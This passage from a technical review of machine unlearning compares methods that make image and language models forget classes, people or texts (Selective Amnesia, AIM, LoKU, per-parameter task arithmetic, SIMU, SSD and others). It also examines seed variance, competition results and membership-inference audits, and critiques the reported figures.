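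They tested the two protective terms while training a CIFAR-10 generator to produce noise instead of aeroplanes. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Precision measures how realistic the images are, and recall how varied. All three cover the nine remaining classes. The last column gives a separate classifier's average probability that images generated for the aeroplane label show aeroplanes.

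| Model | FID | Precision | Recall | Probability of aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.67 | 0.390 | 0.788 | 97.9% |
| Trained on nine classes only | 9.46 | 0.399 | 0.783 | – |
| Replay, $\lambda=1$ | 19.3 | 0.286 | 0.770 | 70.0% |
| Replay, $\lambda=10$ | 9.08 | 0.412 | 0.767 | 15.6% |
| Replay, $\lambda=100$ | 8.33 | 0.429 | 0.758 | 23.5% |
| No replay, $\lambda=10$ | 126 | 0.030 | 0.268 | 73.7% |

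The penalty did not protect the other classes without replay, and weakening it tenfold with replay in place doubled the FID. Both terms therefore contributed, but it is unclear how much the Fisher scores themselves helped, because no run left out the penalty or applied it equally to every weight. At $\lambda=10$, the images became slightly more realistic and slightly less varied, which Heng and Soh interpret as mild overfitting to the 5,000 replayed images. The loss of variety was greater on STL-10, a collection of larger photographs, where recall fell from 0.796 to 0.713 and FID rose from 14.5 to 18.0.

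In a test on Stable Diffusion v1.4, which generates images from text, Selective Amnesia replaced Brad Pitt with "a middle aged man". In images generated from prompts naming the actor, a celebrity detector's average probability for Brad Pitt fell from 61% to 7.5%. ESD, a method designed for this type of generator, lowered it to 2.0%, but 35% of its images contained no face, compared with 6% for Selective Amnesia and 10% for the original model.

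The edit also affected pictures of similar people. After the model forgot Angelina Jolie, its pictures of Jennifer Aniston changed slightly, while those of Oprah Winfrey and Jackie Chan hardly did. Heng and Soh suggest that the model associates the two actresses more closely because they are both women of similar ethnicity. Their evidence is a handful of sample images, with no measurements. Updating only the layers that link the text to the image avoided the change, but Heng and Soh found that this version worked less well on prompts that evoke a person without naming them, such as one for a film character Jolie played.

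Nudity was harder to remove because many prompts evoke it indirectly, for example by naming an artist. On 4,703 such prompts, a detector counted 809 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 292 after Selective Amnesia and 133 after ESD.

### A stored Fisher matrix in place of retained photographs

Some models can answer questions about photographs but cannot generate them, so they cannot replay pictures of the people they should still recognise. *AIM* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for an operator who has photographs of the person to forget but no longer has photographs of anyone else.

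AIM first learns a faint pattern that, when added to the person's photographs, makes the model decline to identify them. It then trains the vision encoder, the part that turns a photograph into features for the language model, to produce the same features without the pattern. The language model stays frozen. Each update is

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,(F_{\text{all}}-F_f)^{-1}g_f$$

Here $g_f$ is the gradient of the distance to the target features, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. After the original training, the operator computes $F_{\text{all}}$ over everyone in the data and stores it. When a request arrives, the operator computes $F_f$ from the forgotten person's photographs and subtracts it from $F_{\text{all}}$ to estimate the retain set's matrix. These matrices measure how sensitive the image features, not the final answers, are to each weight.

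In practice, AIM uses only the diagonal and adds the average score to every entry to limit the largest steps. For example, if the average is 1, the steps for two weights with equal forget gradients and scores of 0.04 and 4 differ by a factor of about 5 instead of 100.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two models on photographs and facts about people, then had the models unlearn 5% or 10% of those people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. The ReMem figures are based on exact keyword matches, while the MLLMU-Bench figures are classification accuracy.

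| Model and benchmark | People removed | Forgotten people: before | After | Retained people: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ReMem | 5% | 93.3% | 30.0% | 100% | 76.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ReMem | 10% | 91.7% | 38.3% | 100% | 78.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MLLMU-Bench | 5% | 39.2% | 35.2% | 39.0% | 38.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MLLMU-Bench | 10% | 43.2% | 39.2% | 38.6% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MLLMU-Bench | 5% | 68.0% | 53.6% | 69.0% | 66.4% |
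| Qwen3-VL-8B, MLLMU-Bench | 10% | 71.2% | 62.4% | 68.7% | 65.7% |

On MLLMU-Bench, LLaVA lost less than a point on retained people, but it also forgot little. It forgot far more on ReMem, but lost over 20 points on retained people. Gradient ascent, which also uses only the forgotten people's photographs, did much worse. After gradient ascent removed 10% of the people, LLaVA scored almost zero on both benchmarks.

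AIM left other visual abilities mostly intact. Lee and colleagues asked LLaVA simple questions about the forgotten people's photographs, such as whether the person wears glasses. After unlearning with AIM, 82.7% of its answers kept the same meaning, as judged by another language model. The figure was 33.3% for MMUnlearner, a method with access to the retained photographs.

The stored matrix can be wrong in two ways. The subtraction may estimate the retain set's matrix poorly, and unlearning may change that matrix while the method still uses the old one. Lee and colleagues checked both on LLaVA and ReMem with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional. The estimate had a similarity of about 0.99 to a directly computed matrix, but the retain set's matrices before and after unlearning had a similarity of only 0.67 to 0.79.

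The shift is considerable, although they call it modest and say it leaves the stored matrix valid. If two sets of scores have the same overall size, a cosine of 0.79 means the difference between them is 65% as large as either set, and a cosine of 0.67 means 81%. Scores cannot be negative, and the largest ones dominate the cosine, so many smaller scores could have changed without affecting it much. Some of the difference may also be random error, since Lee and colleagues estimated the diagonals by random sampling.

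The result matters for selective synaptic dampening, which also relies on stored scores. Outdated scores should do more harm as unlearning requests accumulate. LLaVA's accuracy on retained people was 69.3% after unlearning 5% of the people in ReMem and then another 5%, compared with 78.8% after unlearning all 10% at once. Unlearning in two steps also left slightly more information about the forgotten people in the model. All the AIM results come from one random seed, so the cause of this gap is uncertain.

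### Adapters that start from Fisher scores

Low-rank adaptation freezes a layer's original weights $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product $BA$ is added to $W$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an adapter of rank 16 has 32,000 trainable weights instead of a million. $BA$ normally starts at zero, so the adapter's starting point does not depend on what the model should forget.

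Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, start it from the part of $W$ that matters most to the forget set. They divide each weight's empirical Fisher score on the forget set by its score on the retain set, add up these ratios along each row of $W$, and place the square roots of the sums in a diagonal matrix $D$. The starting adapter minimises

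$$\lVert D\,(W-BA)\rVert$$

so it reproduces rows with high ratios most accurately. The method, called FILA, subtracts this adapter from the frozen weights, which leaves the model's output unchanged at the start. Training then changes only the extracted part.

Adding up the ratios gives a row with ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 97 the same score as a row with four ratios of 25, so a single weight with a retain score near zero can make its whole row look important. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) mentions another inaccuracy, which a later method, VILA, addresses. FILA treats the average squared gradient as a variance, but the two are equal only if the average gradient is zero. For gradients of 3 and 5, the average square is 17 and the variance is 1.

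Cha and colleagues combined FILA with a new loss. Gradient ascent can lower the probability of the next word without limit, which eventually ruins the model. For a text $x$ with next word $x_t$, their inverted hinge loss is

$$1+p(x_t)-\max_{v\ne x_t}p(v)$$

Minimising this loss raises the probability of the most likely alternative word, and the loss cannot fall below zero. LoKU combines this loss with FILA.

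Cha and colleagues tested the method on GPT-Neo, a family of language models trained on the Pile. Each forget set contained 32 passages that are easy to extract from such models. They had no retrained model to compare against, so they stopped unlearning when the model reproduced these passages less well than passages it had never seen. "Gradient difference" raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. "Reasoning" is average accuracy on nine classification benchmarks, and perplexity is measured on the Pile.

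| Method | Weights trained | 1.3B model: reasoning | Perplexity | 2.7B model: reasoning | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 49.8% | 11.5 | 52.3% | 10.4 |
| Gradient difference | all | 48.4% | 10.8 | 51.8% | 17.9 |
| Hinge loss | all | 48.4% | 11.0 | 51.8% | 10.7 |
| Gradient difference | adapter | 45.0% | 31.8 | 45.9% | 61.1 |
| Gradient difference with FILA | adapter | 44.2% | 54.5 | 44.8% | 68.7 |
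| Hinge loss | adapter | 47.1% | 14.9 | 49.6% | 22.2 |
| Hinge loss with FILA (LoKU) | adapter | 48.3% | 14.7 | 49.6% | 16.0 |

With either loss, freezing the original weights and training an adapter with about 1% as many weights damaged the model more than training all the weights. An adapter can change a layer in only a few directions, so it often needed more passes through the data, or failed to forget within the limit of 20 passes. LoKU needs less computation than full training, but it does not preserve utility better.

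Starting from the Fisher scores made forgetting faster, but whether it reduced the damage depended on the loss. With the hinge loss, it cut the number of passes for the larger model from 17.8 to 10.3 and lowered perplexity. With gradient difference, it halved the number of passes but raised perplexity in both models. Cha and colleagues explain that FILA speeds up whatever the loss does, including its tendency to diverge. On TOFU, FILA sometimes pushed Llama2-7B past the retrained model's behaviour, which made the two models easier to tell apart again.

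Ataee and Triantafillou independently tested LoKU on removing a concept, hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, from Llama-3.1-8B. The model collapsed instead of forgetting selectively. Accuracy on WMDP, a benchmark of such knowledge, fell by 58.9% of its original value. Accuracy on questions about virology, college biology and computer security that the model should still answer fell by 59.0%, and perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text rose about a thousandfold. Gradient difference had a similar effect. With RMU, which disrupts the model's internal response to hazardous text, accuracy fell by 48.4% on WMDP and 27.9% on the questions the model should still answer.

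The difference in forgetting targets probably explains part of the disagreement with the original study. Thirty-two passages are a small, well-defined forget set, whereas hazardous biology shares vocabulary, facts and reasoning with ordinary biology. The two studies also used different models and settings, and Cha and colleagues stopped training as soon as the passages met their forgetting criterion.

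### Subtracting a change weight by weight

Task arithmetic unlearns without any training against the forget set. The operator fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the forget set alone, records how far each weight moved, and subtracts these changes from the model that should forget. But the changes also contain general lessons, such as how to answer a question about an author, and subtracting them damages retained knowledge. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, therefore multiply each weight's change by a factor between 0 and 1:

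$$w_i^{\text{new}}=w_i^{\text{full}}-\frac{|g_{f,i}|^{\tau}}{|g_{f,i}|^{\tau}+|g_{r,i}|^{\tau}}\,\big(w_i^{\text{forget}}-w_i^{0}\big)$$

Here $w^0$ are the original weights, $w^{\text{full}}$ the weights after training on all the authors, and $w^{\text{forget}}$ the weights after training on the forget set alone. The gradients $g_f$ and $g_r$ are computed on the forget and retain sets. If a weight's forget gradient is three times its retain gradient, the operator subtracts 75% of the change with $\tau=1$ and 90% with $\tau=2$. If the two gradients are equal, it subtracts half with either value of $\tau$.

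Cai and colleagues call the version with $\tau=2$ the Fisher version, but it squares the average gradient instead of averaging the squared gradients. This is the batch shortcut applied to the whole data set. A weight that matters to many retained authors can get almost no protection if the gradients for those authors cancel out.

On TOFU, forget quality is the logarithm of the p-value from a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's answers about the forgotten authors with the retrained model's. A score of 0 means the test detects no difference. With base-10 logarithms, a score below −1.3 means the difference is significant at the 5% level. The utility score combines results on the retained authors, real authors and facts about the world. Extraction strength measures how much of an answer the model can complete word for word when given the beginning. The figures are averages over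 removing 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors.

| Llama-3.2 model | Method | Forget quality | Utility | Extraction strength: forgotten authors | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Before unlearning | −11.8 | 0.599 | 0.726 | 0.737 |
| 1B | Retrained | 0 | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.748 |
| 1B | Plain task arithmetic | −6.2 | 0.495 | 0.059 | 0.207 |
| 1B | Gradient version | −0.7 | 0.556 | 0.072 | 0.376 |
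| 1B | Fisher version | −0.9 | 0.562 | 0.080 | 0.414 |
| 3B | Before unlearning | −14.0 | 0.666 | 0.899 | 0.884 |
| 3B | Retrained | 0 | 0.657 | 0.066 | 0.887 |
| 3B | Plain task arithmetic | −5.3 | 0.612 | 0.058 | 0.304 |
| 3B | Gradient version | −0.7 | 0.664 | 0.082 | 0.563 |
| 3B | Fisher version | −1.2 | 0.665 | 0.092 | 0.613 |

Scaling each weight's change separately improved both forgetting and utility. The choice between gradients and squared gradients mattered much less. Squaring preserved slightly more retained knowledge but led to slightly less forgetting.

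However, the utility score does not show a substantial loss on the retained authors. After unlearning with the Fisher version, the 3B model had a higher utility score than the retrained model, but its extraction strength on those authors was only 0.613, compared with 0.887 for the retrained model. Two thirds of the utility score comes from real authors and world facts, which the model knew before it learned about the invented authors, so an operator would have needed a separate measure to notice the damage to the retained fine-tuning data.

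Forget quality also depends on the size of the forget set. Before unlearning, the 1B model scored −2.2 when the forget set covered 1% of the authors and −11.8 when it covered 5%. The 1% set has only 40 questions, so the test detects differences less reliably.

Part of the improvement could come from subtracting less overall. Cai and colleagues checked this by multiplying every change by the same constant. The best constants gave reasonable forget quality, but the results were very sensitive to which constant was used. With random factors between 0 and 1, the results varied widely. Both gradient-based versions did better than these alternatives and had no constant to tune.

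### Masks and pruned neurons

*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) freezes most of a language model and updates the neurons that contribute most to the forgotten answers, along with parts of the attention layers, which combine information from different words. It scores each neuron by raising its activity from zero to its usual level in equal steps and adding up the resulting effects on the loss. It then selects neurons that score above a set fraction of the highest score in their layer. Like SalUn's mask, SIMU's is computed without the retain set.

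They then train with gradient difference and Sophia, an optimiser that updates each weight by

$$\Delta w_i=-\eta\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\bar g_i}{\max(\gamma H_i,\epsilon)},\,1\right)$$

where $\bar g_i$ is a running average of the gradient and $H_i$ a running average of its square, much like a diagonal empirical Fisher score. The constant $\gamma$ scales this average, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The clipping limits each step to the learning rate $\eta$, so a tiny $H_i$ cannot produce a huge step.

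The table compares SIMU with a version that uses the same loss and type of optimiser but no mask. The TOFU figures are percentages of exact matches, and the LUME figures are a similar knowledge score. LUME contains creative texts, invented personal details and real documents.

| Model and benchmark | Questions about | Original | No mask | SIMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, TOFU | forgotten authors | 85.3% | 10.3% | 20.0% |
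| | retained authors | 85.8% | 72.3% | 78.0% |
| | world facts | 86.3% | 82.1% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-1B, TOFU | forgotten authors | 77.5% | 22.8% | 10.3% |
| | retained authors | 78.8% | 78.0% | 75.5% |
| | world facts | 48.7% | 38.5% | 42.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B, LUME | forgotten texts | 79.8% | 0% | 0% |
| | retained texts | 77.4% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| OLMo-1B, LUME | forgotten texts | 86.9% | 0% | 0% |
| | retained texts | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.4% |

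On TOFU, the mask preserved more of LLaMA2-7B's retained knowledge but also left more of the knowledge it was meant to forget. LUME is the fairer comparison because the model scored zero on the forgotten texts both with and without the mask, and the mask kept its average retained score nine points higher. However, the mask did worse on retained creative texts, where the score fell from 82.4% to 47.3% with it and to 55.0% without it. OLMo-1B hardly benefited from the mask on LUME, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the larger model stores the forgotten material in fewer neurons. The comparison did not include a random mask, so the choice of neurons may not have mattered.

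SIMU may also forget too much. After unlearning, answers about the forgotten authors had ROUGE-L scores (word overlap with the correct answer) of 0.02 on LLaMA2-7B and 0.003 on OLMo-1B. A model that had never learned about these authors would probably score higher, because it would still repeat some words from the question and share some common words with the correct answer. Scores this low could therefore make the forgotten authors easy to identify.

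MANU uses retained photographs to choose which neurons to prune in models that combine images and text. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, its results depended strongly on the benchmark. When LLaVA had to forget 5% of the people in ReMem, its accuracy fell from 93.3% to 20.0% on the forgotten people and only from 100% to 96.9% on the retained ones. MANU did much better there than AIM, which had no retained photographs. On MLLMU-Bench, LLaVA's accuracy on the forgotten people rose slightly, from 39.2% to 40.8%. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the forgotten people in that benchmark fell from 68.0% to 49.6%, but it also fell from 69.0% to 61.9% on retained people and from 74.4% to 68.9% on real celebrities.

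### Removing directions with low curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) suppresses memorised text without a forget set. The method approximates each layer's curvature with K-FAC, the Kronecker factorisation that keeps some of the interactions between weights. It then splits the layer's weights into directions, orders them by curvature and removes the flattest.

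The idea is that general skills rely on directions shared across many texts, while a memorised passage relies on directions that matter for almost nothing else. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 on every text, and another has a curvature of 1,000 on one text in 100,000 and zero on the rest. The second direction's average curvature is only 0.01, compared with 1 for the first, so removing it barely affects the average text but can destroy the model's recall of the memorised one. Removing directions with low average curvature suppressed memorisation better than a strong competing method trained specifically to unlearn it.

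Any method that changes weights because their average score is low can damage rare but useful knowledge, which can also have a low average score. The study found that logical reasoning, fact recall and arithmetic depend to different degrees on directions of high and low curvature. Arithmetic used directions more like those for memorised text, while logical reasoning used directions more like those for other text. Arithmetic is therefore more exposed to unintended damage from this kind of edit. The researchers also caution that some uncommon directions may hold precise and sophisticated structure instead of memorised text, and that their estimates of the lowest curvatures, which determine what the method removes, may be numerically unstable.

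## Repeated training runs and independent benchmarks

An accuracy table in an unlearning paper often gives results for a single trained network. The researchers train it once, run the unlearning method on it several times and report the average. But two networks trained on the same data from different random seeds can store the same knowledge in different weights, so a method that picks out individual weights may work on one network and ruin the other. Rerunning the method on one network cannot reveal this difference. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), for example, makes no random choices, so its reruns should all give the same result even if the network is highly untypical.

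### Seventy-five training runs

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, measured how much unlearning results depend on the seed used to train the original network. They trained ResNet-18 from 75 seeds on CIFAR-20 and CIFAR-100, then ran each unlearning method ten times on every trained network. They removed five classes from each data set, one at a time, and measured accuracy on test images of the retained and forgotten classes.

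The variance of a result has one part from training and another from unlearning. If a study averages over $I$ trained networks with $J$ unlearning runs on each, the variance of its average is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

Repeating the unlearning on one trained network reduces only the error due to variation between unlearning runs. In the SSD developers' own implementation, the variance in retain accuracy averaged 120 between networks and 40 between runs on the same network. A researcher who ran this code ten times on one network would typically see a standard deviation of 6.4 points and calculate a standard error of 2.0 points, when the true error was 11.1. Running it once on each of ten networks would reduce the true error to 4.0 points.

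The table gives the square roots of the average variances, in percentage points. Bad Teacher trains the network to match the original network on retained images and an untrained network on forgotten ones. The corrected code fixes a fault in how SSD and its loss-free version calculate their scores.

| Method | Retain accuracy: between training runs | Between unlearning runs | Forget accuracy: between training runs | Between unlearning runs |
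|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, original code | 11.0 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| SSD, corrected code | 9.6 | 0 | 21.3 | 0 |
| Loss-free SSD, original code | 3.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss-free SSD, corrected code | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Random labels | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

SSD's instability was concentrated in some of the ten combinations of class and data set. With the original code, the average variance was 120, with a standard deviation of 195 across the combinations. These figures would be almost the same if three combinations had a standard deviation of 20 points between runs and the other seven had none. With the corrected code, the average variance was 93 and its standard deviation 167, so the instability was still very uneven.

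This makes single failures hard to interpret. SSD badly damaged Foster and colleagues' network in the test with images of babies, but the cause could have been either the class or that particular network. Distinguishing the two would require repeating the test on more trained networks.

Estimating such an unstable result precisely would take an impractical number of training runs. Lanyon and colleagues calculate that a 95% confidence interval two points wide would need an average of 358 trained networks for the retain accuracy of corrected SSD, and 1,749 for its forget accuracy. Corrected loss-free SSD needs only one network for either measure. Evaluations that use hundreds of networks or more need a lot of hardware. *SUPREME* (2026) is a framework for running reproducible tests of image unlearning on several graphics processors at once.

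Results can vary more between unlearning runs than between training runs. When the forget set was only part of a CIFAR-20 class, forget accuracy after training on random labels varied by 6.6 points between unlearning runs and 2.7 between training runs. Corrected loss-free SSD was also less stable in this test. Its forget accuracy varied by 6.6 points between training runs, although retain accuracy varied by only 0.3.

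Lanyon and colleagues found the same problem in a language model in a small test on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B from five seeds and made each copy forget 1% of the authors. After gradient ascent, utility and forget quality varied over nearly their full range. Fine-tuning took about ten minutes per copy, so it is practical to test more than one.

### The fault in the SSD code

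The code that Foster and colleagues released uses the batch shortcut, averaging the gradients in each batch of images before squaring them. The result depends on which images share a batch, and the code shuffles the images, so this implementation of SSD is slightly random even though the method itself is deterministic. The shuffling may also explain some of the spread that Foster and colleagues found when they removed different random samples from one network.

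The fault can also change which weights SSD selects. Suppose a weight's gradients have mean 1 and variance 1 on the forget set, and mean 0 and variance 1 on the full training data. The correct scores are 2 and 1, so the ratio is 2 and SSD with a threshold of 10 does not change the weight. Averaging over batches of 64 divides the variances by 64. The scores become about 1.016 and 0.016, the ratio rises to 65, and SSD shrinks the weight to less than 2% of its value.

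This probably explains why SSD's forget accuracy varied by 21 points between trained networks with the corrected code and the same threshold, when it had hardly differed with the original code. Correct scores give lower ratios for weights like the one in the example, so SSD may have shrunk too few weights to forget the class in some networks. Lanyon and colleagues did not search for a new threshold, so their results do not show that the correct formula works less well. They describe the corrected methods as more stable across training runs, which is true of retain accuracy but not of SSD's forget accuracy.

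### The NeurIPS competition

A second problem for independent comparisons is that developers usually tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. A 2023 competition for the machine learning conference NeurIPS partly avoided this by giving all entrants the same hidden test. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition and analyses the best entries.

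The 1,121 teams worked on a ResNet-18 that estimates age from photographs of faces, and had to make it forget about 2% of its training data. No person appeared in both the forget and retain sets. Entrants never saw the photographs or the trained models, and unlearning could take at most about a fifth as long as retraining.

The organisers ran each entry 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models. For each forgotten photograph, they searched for the cut-offs in the models' confidence that best separated the unlearned models from the retrained ones. If the best attack mistakes a share $p$ of one group for the other, and a share $q$ the other way round, the remaining difference is approximately

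$$\varepsilon=\max\left(\ln\frac{1-p}{q},\ \ln\frac{1-q}{p}\right)$$

An attack with false positive and false negative rates of 10% gives an $\varepsilon$ of 2.2, while one with rates of 40% gives 0.4. A photograph's score halves each time $\varepsilon$ rises by 0.5. The final score is the average over all forgotten photographs, multiplied by the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy to the retrained model's on the retained data, and by the same ratio on the test data.

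All 512 unlearned models came from one original model. For their later analysis, Triantafillou and colleagues also trained new original models for every estimate. The ranking of the leading methods mostly held, but the single-model procedure had underestimated the winning entry, which was the most deterministic because it added no noise. When such a method starts from one model, it may be unable to reproduce the variety among retrained models. Testing on a single network can therefore make a deterministic method look worse than it is, as well as better.

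Methods that reset weights did well. The second-placed entry, Masked Small Gradients, adds the gradients for lowering the retain loss and raising the forget loss. It resets the 30% of convolutional weights with the smallest totals, then trains on the retain set while scaling updates to the other convolutional weights to a tenth. A small total can mean that a weight matters little to either loss, or that its two gradients cancel. The fourth-placed entry, Prune-Reinitialize-Match-Quantize, resets the smallest 99% of weights before retraining. It had the best forgetting score of the entries analysed, but also the largest penalty for reduced accuracy.

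Several entries scored higher than both SalUn, which masks weights by their forget gradient, and the penalty that favours small weights. Triantafillou and colleagues tuned both methods for the comparison, but the entrants had developed theirs for this score. The comparison did not include Fisher forgetting.

Methods that did well on the face data did not always do well on other data. On a similarly sized dataset of handwritten characters, the organisers tried up to 27 settings per method and found none that worked well for the winning entry. The method that resets 99% of the weights was by far the best when they kept its settings from the face test. Training on random labels, one of the simplest methods, beat some of the top entries after light tuning.

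### Eighteen methods with equal tuning

In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) tested seven competition entries and eleven other methods more widely, on five image datasets with ResNet-18 and on four of the five with TinyViT, a vision transformer of about the same size. In all nine tests, the methods had to forget a random 10% of the training images. The researchers tried 300 settings for each method and applied the best to ten networks trained from different seeds.

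One score measured accuracy by dividing the unlearned model's retain, forget and test accuracy by the retrained model's, then adding up how far the three ratios were from 1. A second score measured how well a membership inference attack could tell forgotten images from unseen ones. The attack used equal numbers of both, which avoided the imbalance that made the attack in the un-pruning study unreliable. For each test, a clustering algorithm sorted the methods into three groups. A method that did not produce ten usable models counted as failed.

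| Method | Tests in the top group for accuracy, out of 9 | In the top group against the attack | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked Small Gradients | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Convolution Transpose | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Prune-Reinitialize-Match-Quantize | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| SalUn | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Random labels | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| CF-k (trains only the last layers) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
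| Influence unlearning | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| EU-k (resets and trains the last layers) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Fisher forgetting failed every test that Cadet and colleagues ran. One of these, which removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18, closely matched the test in which Jia and colleagues had kept retain accuracy at 92%. The failure is closer to the collapse that Foster and colleagues found, though a lack of tuning is a less likely explanation here because each method had 300 trials. Cadet and colleagues do not explain what made a model unusable or give the failed models' accuracy, so the cause remains unclear.

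The simplest methods did surprisingly well. Further training on the retain set tied for first place on accuracy. Convolution Transpose, which swaps rows and columns in the convolutional weights and then trains on the retain set, was in the top group against the attack in every test. It had placed fifth in the competition, but the organisers had been unable to reproduce the entry.

SalUn's mask brought little benefit. SalUn was closer than ordinary random labelling to the retrained model's accuracy in two tests, equally close in three and further away in four. This comparison is fairer than the original because both methods trained on retained images and each had 300 trials.

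Results for individual data sets were much less consistent than the overall ranking suggests. The table gives retain, forget and test accuracy on CIFAR-100, in per cent.

| Model | ResNet-18 | TinyViT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 / 98 / 56 | 87 / 87 / 61 |
| Retrained | 100 / 55 / 55 | 100 / 60 / 60 |
| Fine-tuning | 98 / 55 / 54 | 100 / 56 / 55 |
| Masked Small Gradients | 91 / 38 / 38 | 97 / 57 / 56 |
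| Prune-Reinitialize-Match-Quantize | 97 / 47 / 46 | 95 / 62 / 57 |
| SalUn | 98 / 49 / 51 | 97 / 58 / 57 |
| CF-k | 100 / 83 / 56 | 24 / 18 / 18 |

Masked Small Gradients, the best method overall, lowered test accuracy by 17 points on ResNet-18 compared with retraining, but by only four points on TinyViT. With TinyViT, CF-k came closest of all methods to the retrained model on CIFAR-10 but ranked last on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, SalUn ranked seventh when applied to ResNet-18 and tied for first when applied to TinyViT.

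The ranking also gives every test equal weight, including some that required hardly any forgetting. On handwritten digits, the original ResNet-18 was already 99% to 100% accurate on all three sets, as was the retrained one, and the attack could barely tell forgotten images from unseen ones. Reaching the top group is therefore much easier on that test than on CIFAR-100.

Cadet and colleagues chose the settings by comparing unlearned models with retrained ones, so the results show what each method can achieve with guidance an operator would not have. They did not test removing whole classes, where Fisher noise and SSD had done better in their developers' experiments.

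### Whether the forgotten images still look like training data

Repeated runs measure how reliably a method produces the same accuracy, but they cannot show whether the information is gone. When corrected loss-free SSD removed a class, it gave the same forget accuracy for every trained network, but a method that only deleted the output for that class would also do this.

Membership inference addresses this question more directly, but an ordinary attack can miss a lot. Against Masked Small Gradients on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the attack was right 50% of the time, the same as chance. The network was 38% accurate on both forgotten and unseen images, so damage that affected both sets equally counted as perfect forgetting.

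A correct guess by the attack also does not prove that a model remembers an image. The attack identified 10% of the forgotten CIFAR-100 images correctly in all ten retrained ResNet-18 networks, which had never trained on them. Random guessing would do this for only 0.1% of images. The images identified every time were probably easy for any network to classify, and the attack wrongly counted this as evidence of memory.

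A likelihood-ratio attack accounts for such differences by testing each image separately. It compares the model's output on an image with the outputs of many models that unlearned it and many that never saw it. Cadet and colleagues ran this attack on CIFAR-10 using 640 unlearned models. Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose also resisted this stronger attack, but the test covered only one data set and one type of network.

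Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that even a strong attack can fail to detect that a network still represents forgotten images differently from unseen ones. Unlearning can push the forgotten images into a region of the network's feature space where neither training images nor unseen ones normally lie. An attack that has learned only to separate those two groups may then label the forgotten images as unseen.

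Their audit, statistical membership inference, looks at the forgotten images as a group. It treats the distribution of their features, $\mathcal F_u$, as a mixture of the distributions for training images, $\mathcal F_m$, and unseen images, $\mathcal F_n$:

$$\mathcal F_u\approx(1-\rho)\,\mathcal F_m+\rho\,\mathcal F_n$$

The estimated share $\rho$ is the forgetting score. It should be 0% if the forgotten images still look like training data and 100% if they look entirely unseen. Sun and colleagues applied the audit after removing a random 5% or 10% of CIFAR-100 and of CINIC-10, a larger ten-class dataset. SCRUB trains the network to move away from its original predictions on forgotten images while keeping them on retained ones. The ranges cover different networks and percentages of data removed.

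| Model | Forgetting score, CIFAR-100 | Forgetting score, CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 90–94% | 91–94% |
| SCRUB | 73–78% | 62–69% |
| Fine-tuning | 60–67% | 55–69% |
| Fisher | 33–40% | 39–45% |

Fisher unlearning had the lowest score in every test. This fits the earlier finding by Jia and colleagues that Fisher noise lowered accuracy about equally on forgotten and retained images. Such damage does not make the forgotten images look less like the retained ones, so it adds little to the score in this audit.

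The exact percentages are less certain than the ranking. The retrained models should have scored 100%, and Sun and colleagues do not report a score for a model before unlearning, so it is unclear how close to zero the scale starts. They also do not report the accuracy or noise setting of the Fisher models, so the low scores may partly reflect weak noise.

The audit needs about 20 forgotten images per class, and its result depends on how similar two sets of features must be to count as alike. Making this criterion four times as strict lowered the score for a retrained CIFAR-100 model from 90% to 24%. Images altered to fake unlearning could push the estimate far outside the possible range, which would at least show an auditor that the mixture formula does not apply.

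## Tests of whether forgotten material returns

If a little further training brings forgotten material back faster than a retrained model could learn it, unlearning suppressed the material without removing it. Golatkar and colleagues did this training on the forgotten images, but some later tests use none of the forgotten material.

### Images that return without being shown again

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) removed 500 aeroplane images from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They chose unusual images that a network tends to misclassify unless it has trained on them. With typical or random images, the retrained model was almost always right from the start, so the test could not show whether forgotten material had returned.

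The retrained model classified just under 50% of the unusual images correctly, and further training on the retain set did not change this. Networks unlearned with random labels or SCRUB began near the same accuracy but rose to almost 100% after the same training, although it included none of the forgotten images. The recovery was somewhat weaker when the further training used unseen test images instead of retained ones.

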